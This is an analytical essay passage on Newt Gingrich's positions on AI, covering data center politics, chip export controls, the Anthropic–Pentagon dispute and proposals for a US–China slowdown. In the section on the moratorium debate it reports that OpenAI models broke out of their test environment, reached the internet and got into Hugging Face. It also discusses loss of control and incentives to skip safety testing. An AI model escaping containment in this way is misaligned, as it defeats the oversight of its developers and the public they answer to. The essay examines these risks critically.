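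Some people on Gingrich's side suspect foreign involvement in the backlash against data centers. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Axios, 2026) reported that the social network X had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts stirring up the issue. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds claims about Chinese-linked money and fake cartoons. The propaganda seems real, but experts told Semafor that it was far-fetched to think foreigners had started the backlash, and that Chinese media was more likely exploiting existing divisions. Two hundred accounts can't explain a 71 percent majority, so Gingrich's view that the opponents are sincere but mistaken is more plausible.

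### Would his remedies work?

The industry has tried a smaller version of the persuasion campaign. About nine weeks before the midterms, the advocacy group Build American AI was ready to spend $50 million defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio then held 21 of the 41 local votes, and the industry lost at least 20 of them. These losses are weak evidence against Gingrich's proposal, because he asked for several times as much money and presumably more time.

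His choice of message is more doubtful. Gingrich puts China and national survival first, but when the Rainey Center tested arguments for data centers, the ones about power and water, local taxes and blue-collar jobs did best, with net support of 35 to 37 percent. The center advised combining the China argument with economic ones. In his defense, the best-scoring message began by telling people they had heard a lot of lies about data centers, which is close to what he says.

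Of Gingrich's three remedies, the case-by-case work has the most support, but he gives it one sentence. Tisha Schuller, who led Colorado's oil and gas association during the state's fights over fracking, would start there. She told Egan that executives shouldn't assume their opponents are irrational, and that facts don't persuade people until a company has built some sort of relationship with them. Her example was Meta's July 2026 agreement with Richland Parish, Louisiana, under which the company will double the size of a data center and teachers' bonuses will rise to as much as $50,000. Gingrich's own polling also supports this approach. *Building Consensus* (2026), from America's New Majority Project, reported in January that voters back energy projects when communities benefit, but not when the government takes land by eminent domain.

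Selling federal land is less radical than it sounds. Wolfe (2026), in *Data Center Savior*, notes that Trump signed an order in 2025 easing construction on federal land. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites by April of that year. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, concluded from the early results that a federal site removes one bottleneck. The developer still has to get through environmental review, find power, connect to the grid, raise money and build.

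Selling public land may also be the wrong method, because local zoning normally applies once a private company owns the land. A sale could therefore put the project back before the county board that Gingrich wants to bypass. A lease might avoid some of that, but it would still face political opposition. The Blaze's *Stop feeding Big Tech and start feeding Americans again* objects from the right that Washington is offering public land to AI companies while family farms disappear.

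### Federal preemption and the Action Plan

In 2025 Gingrich suggested that AI requires federal preemption of state laws. Supporters say companies cannot grow fast enough to beat China if every state writes its own rules. Preempting state AI laws would not by itself change zoning rules, so where data centers go is a separate question.

Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation makes the best conservative objection in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025). She argues that the winner will be the country whose people use AI, which is close to Dean Ball's view. China can order its people to adopt the technology, while Americans have to trust it first. She cites surveys in which 83 percent of people in China but 39 percent in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm. She thinks that removing state laws that protect people from AI, without replacing them,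 would make the distrust worse. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against banning such laws.

Dorsey may overrate how much AI adoption depends on trust. She wrote that about 10 percent of American businesses had adopted AI. A year later the Census Bureau's survey put the share at a quarter, even though two-thirds of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People will evidently use tools they are uneasy about. Still, her proposal that Congress pass national standards before overriding conflicting state laws is sensible, and it would give Gingrich his single set of rules. In July 2026, Dorsey and Wagoner also argued in *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* that America needs data centers to keep its lead.

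Gingrich also discussed Trump's AI Action Plan with Neil Chilson in a 2025 podcast episode, Gingrich 360's *Winning the Race*. According to the episode's description, they covered the plan's three aims (faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security), Taiwan's role in making chips, and problems with European regulation.

### Export controls

Chilson returned in 2026, and Gingrich asked him why he had warned that new limits on AI exports could strengthen China. According to the transcript on Gingrich 360, Chilson answered that aggressive controls may slow China in the short term but push it to build its own supply chain, which it could later sell to the world. Gingrich then asked another question without saying whether he agreed.

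The case for controls is that China is weakest in chips. Fox News' *US adversary turns up the heat on America's AI lead* (2026) describes a chip shortage holding back China's rapid expansion of data centers. DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips is further evidence of this weakness. Chilson's warning about incentives is fair, but the Chinese government's 2017 plan already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, so China had reason to build its own before Washington tightened the rules. The controls probably sped up an effort China would have made anyway.

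Gingrich says the next few years will settle who directs AI for a century. If he is right, slowing China now is worth a lot, even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. His premises seem to support chip controls more strongly than his guest does. The controls also complicate the column's argument, because China can't out-produce America in AI by putting up buildings if it lacks the chips to fill them.

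### Research, schools and talent

Gingrich once treated science and education as major parts of national security. He served on the Hart-Rudman commission, which studied the country's security from 1998 to 2001. Its final report ranked the failure to manage science, technology and education as a threat second only to a weapon of mass destruction going off in an American city, and called for doubling federal research spending by 2010. In 2015 he argued in The New York Times for doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health, mainly because of what diseases such as Alzheimer's cost the government. Neither argument was about AI. He came closest to linking AI with science and education policy in his March 2018 column, where he called for heavy investment in AI and a rethinking of adult education.

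"Helping China Win" doesn't mention research budgets, schools or skilled immigration. When Gingrich asked Chilson what America must do to remain the leader, Chilson said the biggest challenge "isn't talent or resources" but self-imposed barriers such as unnecessary regulation. Gingrich replied that America could stay ahead if it recaptured the spirit of building. The Hart-Rudman commissioners would have disagreed with Chilson about talent.

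His emphasis seems to have shifted from spending to removing obstacles for private builders, and the shift began before the fight over data centers. In May 2024, the week of his two columns on AI, 2,000 registered voters were asked in a poll he sponsored to choose between developing AI "as quickly as possible" and limiting it, according to America's New Majority Project (2024). The contrast with his earlier views isn't clear-cut, though, because he never said in 2018 how much of the investment should be public, and his 2019 plan for 5G already relied on private money to build a network on public airwaves.

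## How he treats the dangers of AI itself

Gingrich seldom writes about what could go wrong with AI itself. One exception is a March 2018 Fox News column, published days after the fatal self-driving crash in Tempe. He wrote that people "must constantly work to improve these systems to make sure they are safe", which would take advances in both human and machine learning, and then turned immediately to massive Chinese investment. He saw no conflict between caution and competition, and there is none if, as he assumed, further development is what makes AI safe, because the country that develops AI fastest would then also have the safest AI.

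That reasoning works for self-driving cars, because engineers can study a crash and fix its cause, and the company has good reason to want them to. It doesn't help much with a company that skips tests to release a model first, or with a criminal or government that uses a system that works as designed to do harm. It also doesn't cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can't easily stop it.

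### Fear as the danger

In October 2023 Gingrich interviewed James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, about his report on regulating AI, *Rules for Robots*. The page for Gingrich 360's *Newt's World Episode 622* (2023) asks what the dangers of AI are and what regulations the United States needs, "if any". *Rules for Robots* is more careful than "if any" suggests. It lists twelve kinds of risk, including disinformation, autonomous weapons, government abuse and existential risk, the possibility that AI surpasses human intelligence and acts against human interests. Broughel thinks the likelihood of this last risk is unclear, but he says it deserves careful evaluation because the harm could be so great, and might call for more aggressive measures than the others.

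Broughel's main worry is what William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. Broughel warns that this could put America at a disadvantage in the global race to develop advanced AI. He had already made this argument when he appeared as Gingrich's guest in 2023.

Gingrich was more forthcoming with Neil Chilson in April 2024. According to Gingrich 360's transcript of Episode 688, he said AI would almost certainly be very positive and asked why Americans had drifted into a "fear based response to technological opportunity". Chilson answered that people panic about most new technologies, including novels and bicycles, and later forget they argued about them. He also blamed films such as *The Terminator* and a loss of the frontier spirit. Gingrich then asked whether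 there was "a real danger" that some politicians would introduce European-style bureaucratic control. Chilson agreed and said California had borrowed some of its approach directly from the European Union. Chilson, not Gingrich, brought up China, in a passing remark about America's lead.

The danger Gingrich names in this conversation is regulation. He and Chilson discuss how AI might help people with Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but they don't examine how it might seriously hurt anyone. Chilson's history of false alarms also can't show whether fears about AI are justified. People did panic about bicycles, but they were right to worry about leaded gasoline.

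His next interviews on the subject were not all so one-sided. In Gingrich 360's *Episode 811*, from February 2025, Chilson described how an AI summit in France had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness. But that April, Gingrich interviewed the journalist Gary Rivlin. According to Gingrich 360, Rivlin was hopeful about AI in health care but warned of big technology companies' control over it and saw a need for government regulation.

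### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026, Gingrich discussed a more concrete case, that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, in Gingrich 360's *Episode 956*. Anthropic's Claude Gov was the first AI model on the military's classified systems. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use it for surveillance or autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met but did not agree. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

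Gingrich took up the dispute again when Chilson returned in mid-2026. His questions in the edited transcript on Gingrich 360 show which way he leaned. He asked whether other industries claim a right to approve how the government uses their products, and whether the authority to make military decisions should "ever reside with technology companies". Chilson said no, because elected leaders and military officials, unlike companies, answer to the public. He also explained that the Pentagon was bothered that a company might be able to cut off its AI in the middle of an operation, since AI is usually a continuing service.

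That is a fair reason for the military to want control of the software it depends on. But Anthropic had asked for limits on two uses of its product, not for authority to choose targets or decide when to fight. Chilson himself said companies can always choose not to sell to the government.

Later in the interview, Gingrich said he had noticed "relatively little discussion about government misuse of AI" in Pope Leo's recent encyclical on AI, a 42,000-word letter according to Newt's World's *Episode 985*. Chilson agreed and gave surveillance and social control as examples, especially in China. Surveillance was also one of the two uses that Anthropic had wanted to rule out in the United States. Gingrich doesn't connect the two cases in the transcript, and it's hard to see how he would reconcile them. If governments may misuse AI, something has to restrain them. He could reasonably prefer that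 Congress and the courts do this rather than a company, but he doesn't say what rules they should apply.

Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the conservative Family Research Council, does press for such rules. He backs the race with China and the huge American investment in it. But in *We could win the AI war and still lose all of our freedoms* (2026), he warns that the government could use the same systems against Americans through thousands of small decisions, each made for the sake of speed. He notes that no binding federal standard sets how much human oversight an automated decision about a citizen requires, and he wants Congress to write one.

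Gingrich also asked Chilson whether people are entering a world "we fundamentally don't understand". This is the closest he is known to have come to raising the fear of losing control of AI. Chilson said that in some ways they are, since AI systems resemble complex biological systems and don't always behave predictably. He took some comfort in people having dealt with complex systems before, in biology and economics. Gingrich next asked how America could remain the global leader.

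He had talked about autonomous weapons that April with Wynton Hall, whose larger claims were about military advantage. The episode description on Gingrich 360 mentions the challenges of such weapons and the ethics of using them, but doesn't give either man's conclusions.

### "This revolution is unstoppable"

Gingrich responds to people who want to stop AI in "Helping China Win", his Gingrich 360 column on data centers. He quotes an essay that calls the AI revolution "unstoppable" and says that attempts to halt it would "cede the future" to more courageous people.

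The essay is *The Metamorphosis*, which Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, published in The Atlantic in 2019 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist. It doesn't mention China. Gingrich quotes it accurately but stops just before the three men urge people to accept that AI will spread and ask how it will affect human perception, culture and history. They praise courage in "facing the implications" of an invention, which sounds closer to thinking hard about the dangers than to building faster.

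Most of the essay is about those implications. If AI devises new weapons and tactics in secret, control becomes "elusive, if not impossible". A country that doesn't know what its rival has may be more tempted to strike first. The three men say that new ideas about security will have to include the ability to disconnect an AI system from its network. They warn that governments have an unprecedented capacity to monitor people, which could become a slippery slope "even in the West". As remedies, they discuss auditing AI systems and requiring human involvement in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays. Gingrich mentions none of this. The three men later wrote a book about AI, and the political scientist Joseph Nye, reviewing it in Project Syndicate (2021), concluded that people should address the risks sooner rather than later.

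Gingrich also leaves out the passage in the essay that would help him most. Arms control depends on each side disclosing what it has. The essay argues that with AI, a country's advantage may depend on its rival not knowing what it has, so disclosure during negotiations would give that advantage away. This is a serious objection to any agreement with China on AI, and a better one than the claim that nobody can stop the technology.

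### Stopping alone and slowing together

The argument about ceding the future is strong against a halt by one country, but it doesn't rule out America and China slowing down together. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report in July that recommends the two countries agree to a "verified slowdown", so that the move to superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of one year. Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). More than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington for help with a slowdown plan, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

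Supporters of a joint pause often accept Gingrich's point about stopping alone. One proposal, summarized by Fudan University in Shanghai, calls for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together. The proposal concedes that a single laboratory that stopped would fall behind without doing much for safety.

The debate reached Congress in September 2026. OpenAI had revealed that during testing its AI models broke out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). On September 12 Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, saying that China would overtake America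 (Womack, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

This is almost exactly Gingrich's argument, made by a man who holds his old office. Gingrich is not known to have commented on the moratorium debate or on the voluntary accord that the White House reached with AI companies later that month.

The Hugging Face break-in fits poorly into an argument about rivalry, because an American company lost control of its own models and beating China would not have prevented it. The incident doesn't prove that competition was the cause, but racing could plausibly weaken safety, since testing takes time and developers who skip it can release sooner. Maginnis warns that "urgency is precisely when guardrails disappear", but gives no evidence that this has happened.

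The temptation to skip testing grows with how bad it would be to come second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country that tests carefully has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and, if it avoids one, a 50 percent chance of winning. Skipping the tests raises these to 5 and 60 percent. If winning is worth 1, and losing is as bad as a catastrophe and worth 0, testing is worth 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.50, and skipping is worth 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, so skipping is the better choice. But if second place is worth 0.8, testing is worth about 0.89 and skipping about 0.87, so testing is better. Gingrich tells Americans that the loser forfeits a century, which makes skipping the tests look sensible.

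He could answer that a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful. That's true if the leader uses some of its lead for safety, and it could do so without giving up much of it. If every American company tested each new model for a month before release, and kept working on the next one meanwhile, every model would arrive a month late but the delay wouldn't grow. Epoch AI put the average American lead at seven months. The "unstoppable" argument doesn't rule out such a requirement. Even Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who doesn't want China to win, told Fox News that the country needs guardrails.

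### Would China keep a bargain?

The usual objection to a joint slowdown is that China wouldn't take part. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues that Beijing has made AI dominance a national objective and that any American slowdown "would not be reciprocated". That is probably right if America slows down alone, but under an agreement America could make its own restraint depend on China's. Cheating is the harder problem, because inspectors might find a large data center but would have much more trouble telling what its chips were doing.

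The one precedent is the first agreement between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US, the AI Race* that it took nearly a year to negotiate. He called it relatively low-hanging fruit but thought it showed that such agreements were possible. It is weak evidence that the two countries could agree to a slowdown, since neither had much to gain from letting AI control nuclear weapons.

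The two governments have since taken small steps. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the talks were going on while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

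Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the talks involve no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

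Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week, and Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement. But he described the agreement loosely, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major" actions. Limiting it to major actions would leave room for many smaller attacks without a person involved. He didn't explain how either country would check on the other.
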